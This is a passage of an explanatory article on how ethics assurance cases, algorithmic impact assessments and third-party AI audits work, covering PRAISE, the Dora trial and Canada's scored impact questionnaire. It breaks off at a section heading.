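# Ethics Assurance Cases, Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Third-Party Audits: What Each Establishes and Whether They Change Practice

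## What are ethics assurance cases, impact assessments and audits?

Ethics assurance cases, algorithmic impact assessments and third-party audits are three methods for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is ethically acceptable, for instance whether it treats people fairly or exposes them to unjustified harm. Companies and public bodies apply them to systems that rank job applicants, read medical scans, recognise faces or drive cars. Two parties matter in all three methods: the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for people. Sometimes one organisation is both.

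An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, most often safety, in a stated context of use. In an ethics assurance case, the top claim is that using a particular system in a particular context is ethically acceptable, or that it meets one ethical goal such as fairness. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The top claim is about the service as a whole. It rests on narrower claims, such as that the people who bear the remaining risk also get a fair share of the benefit, and those claims rest on evidence. The example follows PRAISE, an argument pattern, which is a reusable outline for writing individual cases.

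An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented appraisal of a system's likely effects on people and of the measures planned to limit harm. The organisation responsible for the system usually carries it out. In British healthcare, for example, researchers designed an AIA for teams that want to use a national store of medical images. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes it, the team first lists the possible effects of its project, and patients and members of the public then add to the list in a workshop. The team submits the result, with its proposed safeguards, to a committee that decides whether to grant access to the images.

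An audit examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion and reports a finding. In a third-party audit, the examiner is outside both the developer and the deployer, though the audited party may still have chosen and paid the examiner. In the best-known AI example, *Gender Shades*, the audited companies did neither. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and compared each product's gender classification with a label. The products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* recounts.

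### Where the three methods came from

Assurance cases descend from safety cases, which the nuclear industry began to write in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). In Britain, accidents drove the wider use of formal safety documents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy helped bring about a European directive on major industrial hazards. From 1984, British regulations under that directive required safety reports for hazardous sites on land, but not for oil platforms at sea. On 6 July 1988, 167 people died in the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators prepare safety cases, and regulations requiring them took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive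 (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

The older reports on land had only to "give certain information", according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the head of the regulator's offshore division. An offshore operator now had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, and that it had cut or would cut the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The operator bore the burden of proof, and the regulator had to accept or decline the case.

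During the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned the safety case into an explicit argument, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. Later researchers applied the approach to other properties, such as security, and "assurance case" became the general name. Ethical acceptability is a recent addition. An ethics assurance case, like a safety case, applies only to a particular use and setting. The Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case ties the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", and an ethical argument for robo-taxis in one city centre likewise does not carry over to a motorway.

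Impact assessment comes from environmental policy. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Governments and companies adopted the practice for privacy and human rights, and European data protection law now requires an assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed an equivalent for automated decisions in public agencies. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) compared the framework directly to an environmental assessment. Canada's federal government introduced its own version, a scored questionnaire, in April 2020.

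An algorithmic impact assessment examines the effects of an algorithm, but its name, unlike that of an environmental impact assessment, leaves out what is affected, in this case people. The procedure stayed closer to the environmental model. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a regime in which the creator of a system must assess its potential social harms before putting it to use, and must leave documents that others can later use to hold the creator to account.

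The term "audit" comes from two earlier practices with little in common. One is the financial audit. The word is from the Latin for "I hear", because in societies where few people could read, auditors often listened to the accounts read aloud, according to the glossary of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). A modern financial auditor works with the company's cooperation and tests its accounts against published standards. The other is the audit study of social science, a field experiment for detecting discrimination. For example, researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. Others have tested landlords in a similar way. The employers neither commission the test nor know about it, and the researchers test a single hypothesis. *Gender Shades* is an audit of this second kind. The researchers chose the inputs,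 compared the outputs by group and did not need to see the code.

### Why the words are confused

Engineers, accountants and policymakers use "assurance" for different things. For Porter and colleagues it is the general activity of giving people justified confidence in some property of a system, and the assurance case is the written argument that does this work. The accountant's meaning is much narrower. ICAEW lists five features of an assurance engagement:

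- three parties, namely one that prepares the information, one that relies on it and one that gives the conclusion;
- an appropriate subject matter;
- suitable criteria for judging it;
- evidence gathered against those criteria;
- a conclusion in a written report.

By that test, a company that writes an ethics assurance case about its own product has not obtained assurance, however good the argument, because no separate practitioner has reached a conclusion about it. Accountants also don't use the word "assurance" for "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, in which they carry out agreed tests and report the facts without an opinion. An algorithm audit that only reported a table of error rates, without a conclusion, would be closer to such an engagement than to a financial audit.

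Policy writing uses "assurance" even more loosely. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, applied the word to almost every kind of check. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) divides these checks into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard, and includes certification and business audit. Risk assurance starts from an open question about what could go wrong, and includes impact assessment and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. CDEI considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance but optional in risk assurance. A deployer's assessment of its own system therefore counts as assurance for CDEI, though not for an accountant. ICAEW warns that muddled terms can lead to "false assurance", where people place more confidence in a piece of work than it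 can support.

"Audit" and "assessment" are also used inconsistently. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, found that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Five years earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that two terms were each used for two different practices. "Algorithm audit" could mean a bias audit, which is a narrow test of inputs and outputs like the one in *Gender Shades*, or a regulatory inspection, which is a broad check of whether a system complies with rules and normally needs the deployer's cooperation. "Algorithmic impact assessment" could mean a risk assessment before the system goes into use, or an evaluation of what happened to people afterwards. Stanford researchers carried out an evaluation of this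 second kind in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comparing outcomes for children before and after the child welfare office began using a risk-scoring tool.

Classifications of bias audits also differ. The institute grouped them with regulatory inspections as two kinds of audit, while CDEI grouped them with impact assessments because it saw both as ways to find out how a system behaves rather than to check it against a standard.

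The names of these methods can be misleading about who does the assessing. Google researchers published a framework for "internal algorithmic auditing" that a developer's own staff carry out before launch, which is effectively a self-assessment. Google also commissioned an outside consultancy, BSR, to carry out a human rights "impact assessment" of a product for recognising celebrities. One method can also form part of another. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that an impact assessment can include an audit, and Porter and colleagues expect to use both as evidence within an assurance case.

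Bogen classifies reviews by scope and independence rather than by name. Scope ranges from open-ended exploration of possible harms to a single metric. Independence depends on how far the organisation under review controls the choice of systems, the questions and the publication of results. This second scale distinguishes between reviews that are both called audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates from video interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to examine its product, and Bogen rates that arrangement as only moderately independent. The companies in *Gender Shades* had no such control over Buolamwini and Gebru's work.

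### Six questions for comparing reviews

Since the name of a review is a poor guide to its content, it is safer to ask what is claimed, about what object, when, by whom, against which standard, and with what consequence if the result is bad. Similar lists exist. The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted its four practices by what they are, when they happen, who does them and where they came from. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment in several fields, found ten components common to all of them, including the time frame, the assessors, the method and the means of redress. Applied to the three opening examples, the six questions give these answers:

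| Question | Robo-taxi assurance case (hypothetical) | Medical imaging AIA | *Gender Shades* audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | Using the service is ethically acceptable | These are the likely effects, and these the safeguards | Error rates differ by gender and skin type |
| About what object? | One service in one city centre | A project that needs NHS images | Three commercial products |
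| When? | Before the service opens | Before the team gets the data | After the products are on the market |
| By whom? | Developer or operator, with affected people taking part | The project team, with patients and the public | Outside researchers whom the companies neither chose nor paid |
| Against which standard? | Ethical principles; no affected group could reasonably object | No fixed threshold; the judgement of team, public and committee | Equal accuracy across groups |
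| What if the result is bad? | Depends on who must approve the service | The committee can refuse the data | No formal penalty; the companies' names are public |

An assessment can examine a product, a particular use of it or an organisation, and this distinction usually gets too little attention. *Gender Shades* examined products, regardless of who bought them or why. The robo-taxi case covers a vehicle's use in one town, and using the same vehicle in another town would require another case. An audit can also examine an organisation. For example, an auditor may confirm that a developer keeps the technical records the law requires without running the system at all. A reader who hears that someone has "audited the AI" cannot tell which of these was examined.

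A review's standard is also separate from its consequences. In 1993, an offshore operator had to meet a demanding standard, and the regulator could reject its case. *Gender Shades* applied an exact standard but had no legal consequences, while a committee can review an open-ended assessment against a loose standard and still withhold the data.

### Completion, quality and effect

Researchers who study these reviews may measure their completion, quality or effect. Completion means that someone did the review. For example, an agency filed its assessment or a company posted its audit report. Quality means that the review was good for its type. In an assurance case, the evidence has to support the claims. An impact assessment has to cover the people the system will affect, and an audit has to measure what it is supposed to measure. Effect means that there was a substantive change to the system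 itself, a method, a procedure or the decision to deploy. Adding to the documentation does not count.

An assessment can be completed without being done well, and done well without changing practice. The Health Foundation, a British charity that looked at safety cases for healthcare, listed the possibility that they become "a paper exercise" among the risks. Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports, took actions that contradicted the assessment's recommendations. An assessment can also change practice without being done well, since a crude test with a damning headline may get a company to act faster than a careful one.

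Bogen sorts the purposes of reviews into four groups: to inform, to evaluate, to communicate and to change. Bogen observes that nearly all of them rest on an unstated assumption that the organisation will act on what it learns. Counting documents can show whether reviews were completed, and reading them can show their quality, but someone has to examine the system again to establish whether a review had an effect. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini did this a year after *Gender Shades* by repeating the tests on newer versions of the same products.

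Some of a document's effect may come before it is finished, so looking only for reactions to the finished version can miss part of it. Barrell argued in 1992 that preparing a safety case would help operators understand their own risks, apart from any use the regulator made of it. Habli and colleagues raise the same possibility that safety cases work by making engineers think harder about the system while they write. If so, the important change could be a design decision the team made months before anyone outside it read the document.

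## How does an ethics assurance case work?

The top claim of an ethics assurance case, such as "this robo-taxi service is ethically acceptable", is too broad to check directly. The people writing the case therefore divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a survey. They can write the argument in prose, but many prefer Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that came out of the York research on safety cases.

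### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For a robo-taxi service, its main elements would be:

- A goal is a claim that the authors want the reader to accept. The top goal is that using the service for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended setting.
- A strategy explains how narrower claims add up to a broader one, for instance by taking each group of affected people in turn.
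- A sub-goal is one of those narrower claims, such as "pedestrians benefit from the service".
- Context fixes what the words in a goal mean. Here it would say that the taxis carry passengers from the main railway station within an area five miles wide, and it would define "ethically acceptable".
- An assumption is something the authors rely on without arguing for it, perhaps that the number of pedestrians will stay about the same.
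- Evidence, which GSN calls a "solution", is a reference to something outside the diagram, such as a report on road tests.

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a six-step method, taken from safety engineering, for building such a tree. The steps are to state a goal, define its terms, choose a strategy, give the grounds for that strategy, write out the sub-goals it requires, and attach evidence to any claim that doesn't need to be divided further.

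A complete tree supports its conclusion but doesn't prove it. Porter and colleagues call this support "defeasible", meaning that new information can undermine the conclusion even if everything in the original argument was true. For example, good results from road tests in dry weather support the claim that a vehicle is safe, but later results from icy roads could undermine that claim.

### PRAISE and its test of acceptability

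PRAISE is a GSN tree with the upper levels already filled in. Its four main principles come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence means that the people affected by a system benefit from it.
- Non-maleficence means that the system does not cause unjustified harm, including psychological harm, discrimination and invasion of privacy as well as physical injury.
- Respect for human autonomy means that people keep enough control over their own lives. The system should not manipulate or deceive them, it should respond to considerations they would endorse, and they should be able to consent to it and to stop it.
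- Justice means that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected, given the disadvantages some groups already have.

Transparency has a supporting role. It covers how the system works and why people built it as they did, because a reader needs both to judge the other claims.

Porter and colleagues chose these principles because they overlap heavily with the 80 or more sets of AI principles that companies and public bodies published between 2014 and 2019. They also respond to Munn, who calls such principles meaningless, isolated from engineering work and toothless. They answer the charge of meaninglessness fairly well, since anyone writing a case has to define their terms and say how they handled conflicts. They answer the charge of toothlessness by predicting that regulators will increasingly use ethical frameworks when they approve systems, but that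 depends on the regulators.

The top goal, that using the system is ethically acceptable, is met if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and the word "reasonably" is essential because anyone can object to anything. Roughly, an objection is reasonable if it would still hold among people looking for an arrangement that others with the same aim could also accept. Someone who faces a new risk of being run over and gets nothing in return has a reasonable objection, but a competitor that just wants to keep its customers probably does not.

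The claim is about the system's use rather than its design. Porter and colleagues reason that good use cannot make up for unethical development, and that people can misuse a well-designed system, so a claim about use covers both how the system was developed and how it is used.

### One branch of the robo-taxi case

In the diagram, justice sits directly beneath the top goal. In practice, the people writing a case work through benefits, harms and autonomy first, because they need those results to judge whether the distribution is fair. The branch below concerns one benefit, physical safety, for one group, pedestrians.

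| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Top goal | Using the service will be ethically acceptable in this city centre |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected |
| Beneficence | The service benefits each group that the authors have listed as beneficiaries |
| One benefit for one group | Pedestrians are physically safer |
| Assessment of that benefit | The authors have correctly judged its kind, its likelihood and its importance to pedestrians |
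| Likelihood | The safety benefit is as likely as the authors say |
| Evidence | Test results from before the launch, updated by monitoring afterwards |

Because the service is hypothetical, the branch ends with the type of evidence needed rather than actual results. A real operator would need the injury rate for its taxis on comparable streets and the rate for the human-driven cars they replace. The purpose of dividing the claim is to reach this point, where a question about ethics has become a question about road safety data. Porter and colleagues warn that such baseline figures may be scarce. They also leave open how to measure the importance of a benefit, and suggest asking the people concerned.

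The non-maleficence argument also covers pedestrians. If the developer trained the vehicle's vision software on images that did not represent the local population, the software might recognise some pedestrians less reliably than others. Those pedestrians could be at greater risk even though pedestrians as a whole were safer. Three tables list the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group, and the argument about justice uses all three.

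### How the justice argument weighs benefits, risks and autonomy

PRAISE combines the tables without a formula. It first rules out certain combinations of roles, an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the developer and operator cannot remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deploying the system as described would be unacceptable. A large total benefit therefore cannot justify leaving one group with only losses. Taxi drivers who lost their jobs, for example, would need a benefit or meaningful compensation, however many passengers saved money.

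The next question is whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers with disabilities might find the taxis inaccessible, for example, or residents on low incomes might have to travel further to find affordable transport.

Finally, a mixed team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss what remains. The procedure adapts John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium". Participants go back and forth between their judgements about the case, general principles and practical facts, and propose adjustments until they can all endorse the distribution without unpalatable compromises. In the robo-taxi example, they might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if quality falls below a threshold, that the operator guarantees passengers' privacy, and that taxi drivers get retraining or other work.

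Porter and colleagues ask participants in a meeting about taxis to keep to the shared aim of ethical acceptability. They consider it unrealistic to ask participants, as Rawls did, to choose principles as if they did not know their own place in society. They also want an independent person present, such as an ethicist, so that the richest party does not dominate.

### Other ways to build a case

Burr and Leslie let the project team choose the goal. They focus on when the team should build its argument, and their method, "reflect, act, justify", runs through the whole project rather than starting when the system is ready. Their example is a hypothetical tool that ranks incoming hospital patients by their risk of getting worse. While planning, the team reflects on whether the tool might fail some patients, and notices that many people in the area have poor working conditions, which the model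 does not take into account. It acts by changing its plans for collecting data. It then justifies a claim about fairness by citing the records of what it did. While reflecting, the team might also conclude that it should not build the tool.

Burr and Leslie's approach also differs from PRAISE in where its templates come from. Porter and colleagues wrote their template in advance and expect to revise it with affected people. Burr and Leslie prefer to wait until several teams have finished similar cases and then extract the shared structure, because they think this would give the template more legitimacy. Their diagrams are also deliberately simpler than full GSN so that people without training can take part.

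The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a free, open-source tool from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, guides a team through building a case step by step. Teams can start from templates, publish their cases and comment on other people's. The developers acknowledge that a good case needs many participants and repeated discussion, which can take a lot of time and organisational capacity. They say a team can scale the effort to the project.

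Researchers have mainly used the platform to illustrate cases about fairness. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) gives examples for software that analyses heart images and a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) covers the diabetes tool in more detail. The top claim in that case is that the tool is fair. Beneath it are claims that the tool does not discriminate against patients and, more specifically, against marginalised groups of patients. Some of the evidence is statistical, but meeting minutes can also count, for instance to show that a suitably diverse team designed the tool.

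A case about a single property is easier to finish than one about ethical acceptability as a whole, and its claims are easier to check. The tool's developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. A critical reader would ask which patients the selection left out, and a good fairness case should contain the answer. But a case about fairness alone can succeed even if the tool is useless or invades patients' privacy, and it offers no place to weigh those problems against each other.

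Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, stay closer to safety engineering. They start with the losses that people want to prevent and work back to requirements for the system. One such loss is that the system can no longer explain its decisions in a way users understand. A wrong explanation is a hazard that could lead to this loss, and its possible causes include a bad explanation method or unsuitable data. Zhou and Chen derive requirements from these causes, for example that the system must display a measure of how faithfully each explanation reflects the model's actual reasons. The supplier then answers a checklist and provides evidence. An ethics validator marks each answer green or red, and the supplier revises the red ones until the validator and then a regulator are satisfied.

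E-LENS formally lets people other than the supplier reject evidence, which PRAISE does not require. It is weaker on who sets the requirements. Zhou and Chen demonstrate it on software that shortlists job applicants. They define "AI users" as those who rely on the system to inform their decisions, here recruiters. Applicants have no role of their own among the seven stakeholder groups. They could read the finished case as members of the public, but Zhou and Chen leave the public out of their model of who depends on whom. The demonstration describes the process but reports no measurements of the shortlisting software and no changes to it.

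### The trial of PRAISE on Dora

The only published trial of PRAISE on a real system examined Dora, an automated agent that phones patients to discuss their symptoms. By 2023, its developer, Ufonia, had sold it to 12 NHS trusts, which used it mainly to check on patients after cataract surgery. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of those no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

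In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora in four workshops. They were also the participants, three from the University of York and three from Ufonia, with two other people involved early on. The researchers who developed PRAISE and the company that sells Dora were therefore assessing their own method and product.

They nevertheless found problems, mostly for clinicians. Hospitals decide whether to adopt Dora, so an individual clinician has little chance to refuse it. Clinicians also have less ability to intervene once Dora has a list of patients, partly because it can call 80 of them at once, which is also what makes it useful. A clinician might still get the blame if something goes wrong. Kaas and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the responsibility for a system they barely control.

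Setting out benefits and risks by group also showed how uneven the evidence was. For patients, the evidence was a survey in which 170 people with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10. For hospitals, it was an economic analysis that estimated savings of about £2,550 across roughly 90 patients. For clinicians, the team could only say that Dora might reduce burnout by taking over routine calls or increase it by leaving them with only difficult cases.

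The team also worried about patients who are not native English speakers, have complex needs or are uncomfortable on the telephone. It suggested that patients be able to choose a call from a person, that hospitals clarify who is responsible for what, and that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure.

Patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators had not yet taken part, although PRAISE relies on affected people to judge whether the distribution is fair. The team excluded environmental damage and had no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills. It also did not settle when a limit on autonomy becomes "undue". This affects the main result, because the team assumed that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not undue when it found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles.

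Porter and colleagues had named in advance three signs that PRAISE works: people can put it into practice, it raises issues that other methods would miss, and it leads to concrete adjustments. The Dora trial, in which the review was only partly completed, partly supports the first. Kaas and colleagues report that the workshops raised issues that people might otherwise have overlooked, but no other team assessed Dora by a different method for comparison. The workshops also produced suggestions, but Kaas and colleagues do not report that Ufonia or any hospital adopted them, so the trial does not demonstrate the third.

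There is little sign of wider use since then. In August 2026, the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still listed Dora as its only application. In about September 2025, the repository for the Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* on GitHub, a code-sharing site, was more than four years old. It had 29 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and other users had made eight copies. These are weak indicators of use, because a team can run the software privately and a company has no duty to publish its cases.

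Dora has changed. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) describe it as a voice assistant powered by a large language model, and compare how patients respond to earlier and later versions. The 2023 argument was about the earlier system and does not automatically cover the newer one, so someone would have to recheck each claim about how Dora talks to patients.

### How confident can a reader be in the top claim?

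Suppose that a top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and that each is 95% likely. Most people would call each sub-claim well supported. If the ten are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So even though every part of the case looks strong, there is a 40% chance that at least one part is false.

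The sub-claims in a real case are rarely independent, so the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all ten rely on the same test data and only an error in those data could make any of them false, because they are then either all true or all false. The chance falls to 50% if no two sub-claims are ever false together, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up to a 50% chance that one is false.

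Ethics cases can have both kinds of dependence. Burr and Leslie show how a single equality impact assessment can support two claims, so a mistake in it would damage both. Avoiding one failure can also make another more likely. A company that collects little personal data is less likely to violate privacy but more likely to miss discrimination, because it cannot compare results between groups.

Ten is also a small number of sub-claims. The robo-taxi example lists six groups of beneficiaries, and each benefit requires four claims, about its kind, likelihood, importance and monitoring over time. With only one benefit per group, that makes 24 claims before counting any about harms. If each claim is 95% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all 24 hold is about 29%. To guarantee at least a 95% chance that ten sub-claims all hold, however they depend on each other, each would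 have to be 99.5% likely.

There are several reasons not to apply this arithmetic to an ethics case. Porter and colleagues say that PRAISE supports human judgement and is not a procedure for a computer to carry out, and they assign no probabilities to its claims. A probability makes sense for a claim about injuries per million miles, but it is much less clear what it would mean for "this distribution is fair" to be 95% likely, or where the number would come from. Many sub-claims are also not strictly necessary. For example, the service might still be acceptable if the robo-taxis did not improve air quality. Finally, the people making the case can change the system when a claim fails, so they are not simply betting that every claim will hold.

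These are good reasons not to print "60%" on the cover of an assurance case, but confidence in every part still does not justify the same confidence in the whole. Zhou and Chen note that safety engineers study uncertainty in assurance cases both with and without numbers. An author who prefers to avoid numbers can still say which sub-claims are essential, which share evidence and which is the weakest.

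### Writing towards a chosen conclusion

The person who writes an assurance case usually wants the top claim to be true, and the format requires them to support it. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but QinetiQ, an independent adviser, still approved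 the work. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. It also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

Burr and Leslie acknowledge that a team often can't write its full argument until it has the evidence, and may then produce a rationalisation. They recommend starting early, when the argument can still change the design, and publishing the reasoning so that others can attack it. They think this also makes it harder to use a case for "ethics-washing", meaning ethics work done for show. Porter and colleagues want an independent person in the discussion, and Zhou and Chen include outside validators.

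Writing the case early seems to be a better protection than independence. The Nimrod had been in service for decades when its safety case was written, and Dora was already in 12 trusts, so the people involved in both had a reason to find the system acceptable. QinetiQ was independent on paper, but that alone was not enough for the Nimrod. The Dora team did report findings that were awkward for Ufonia, which shows that people with a stake in the result can be candid. But a bad ethics case may be harder to expose than a bad safety case. A fire led to a public inquiry into the Nimrod, while an unfair distribution of risk among patients or clinicians may never produce an event that anyone investigates.

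### Disagreement about what is reasonable

PRAISE's test depends on what people could reasonably reject, and people disagree about that. A taxi driver might see retraining as an insult, while a city council sees it as generous. Porter and colleagues reply that the test depends on what people would accept if they were seeking terms they could justify to each other, so it does not require everyone to actually agree. Burr and colleagues likewise suggest addressing bias in assurance cases through "public reason", the idea in political philosophy that people should justify shared decisions with reasons that others can accept.

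This reply prevents any single person from vetoing a system, but somebody still has to decide whether the driver's objection is reasonable. If the operator decides, the test offers the driver little protection. The same problem arises in deciding who counts as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should include the miners who extract the metals for the hardware, the workers who label images for training, or future generations. They warn that a narrow scope could become "wilful myopia", but leave the question open.

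A case can at least show where people disagree. In the Dora trial, the dispute narrowed from whether the system was ethical to whether clinicians in a public health service should be able to refuse a tool their hospital has chosen. Clinicians and managers can debate that question directly, though the case will not settle it.

### Weak inferences in a tidy diagram

In a GSN diagram, a line between two boxes looks the same whether the inference is strong or weak. A reader may see that every claim has something beneath it and conclude that the argument is sound.

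Burr and Leslie propose writing down the "warrant", Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. In their example, you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is at the door. The warrant is that you were expecting your friend at that time. In a fairness case, a developer might show that it trained a model to satisfy a particular statistical measure and conclude that the model is fair. The missing warrant is that this measure is the right one for the purpose. Burr and Leslie suggest that the team could defend this warrant by showing that a representative group of affected people and experts chose the measure after discussion. GSN has an element for such reasons, called a justification, but it is optional.

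A written warrant gives a critic something definite to challenge, but it does not strengthen the inference. For example, one of Zhou and Chen's requirements is that a system should display explanations next to its decisions. A supplier can satisfy this by demonstrating that explanations appear on the screen, but it would take a test with recruiters to find out whether they understand them.

This weakness also lowers the probability of the top claim. Suppose that even if all ten sub-claims in the earlier example were true, there would be only a 90% chance that the top claim followed from them. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability of the top claim falls from 60% to 54%, and no amount of extra evidence for the sub-claims could raise it above 90%.

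## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

A team carrying out an algorithmic impact assessment starts with a set of questions, rather than with a conclusion to support, as in an ethics assurance case. The answers may lead to a score, a decision by an outside committee, or only a document on file. Canada's federal government converts them into a score under published rules, so its method is the easiest to follow step by step.

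### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an assessment before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Typical examples are decisions about visas and benefits. The directive does not bind private companies, and it exempts systems still in a test environment, according to the copy in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

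The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to limit that risk. Each answer is worth points.

| Area | What the department describes | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and whom the programme serves | 10 | 22 |
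| System | What it can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | | **65** | **169** |
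| Consultation | Whom the department consulted, and what it did with their views | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation** | | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, which determines many of the department's duties. Most of the duties in the table below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive, but the May 2026 instructions still list peer review and human involvement among the duties that increase with the level.

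| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Written documentation | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's most senior official |
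| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that staff took them | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers early, testing the data for bias and telling people how they can challenge a decision. The duty to explain decisions varies by level. At Level I, a department only has to publish a general account of how the system reaches common results. At higher levels, it must give anyone who is refused a benefit an explanation of their own case.

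Because the score is a sum, a system with a severe problem in one area can still get a modest total if its other answers are mild. The impact questions, which deal most directly with effects on people, supply 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the data questions. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31%, or Level II, although a real system with such serious effects would probably pick up points in other areas.

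### How one mitigation point can change the duties

Suppose a department's risk answers add up to 90 points, which is 53% of the maximum and falls in Level III. To qualify for the deduction, the department needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so it must score at least 62.

- With 61 points, it deducts nothing. The score stays at 90 and the system stays at Level III.
- With 62 points, it deducts 15% of 90, which is 13.5. The score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

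Under the 2023 duties, that one point means a person no longer has to make the final decision and the department's most senior official no longer has to approve the system, even though the software may be identical in both cases.

The deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is just above a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between about 86 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between about 128 and 149. A system with the maximum raw score would still score 85% after the deduction, so mitigation can't take the riskiest systems out of Level IV.

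A high threshold is defensible because it stops a department from earning credit for a few token safeguards. But the first 61 points change nothing, and neither do any points after the 62nd, so the score gives a department no reason to improve its safeguards unless doing so would bring it to 62. A department can also earn the full deduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points, or 87% of the total.

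### When a department doesn't know the answer

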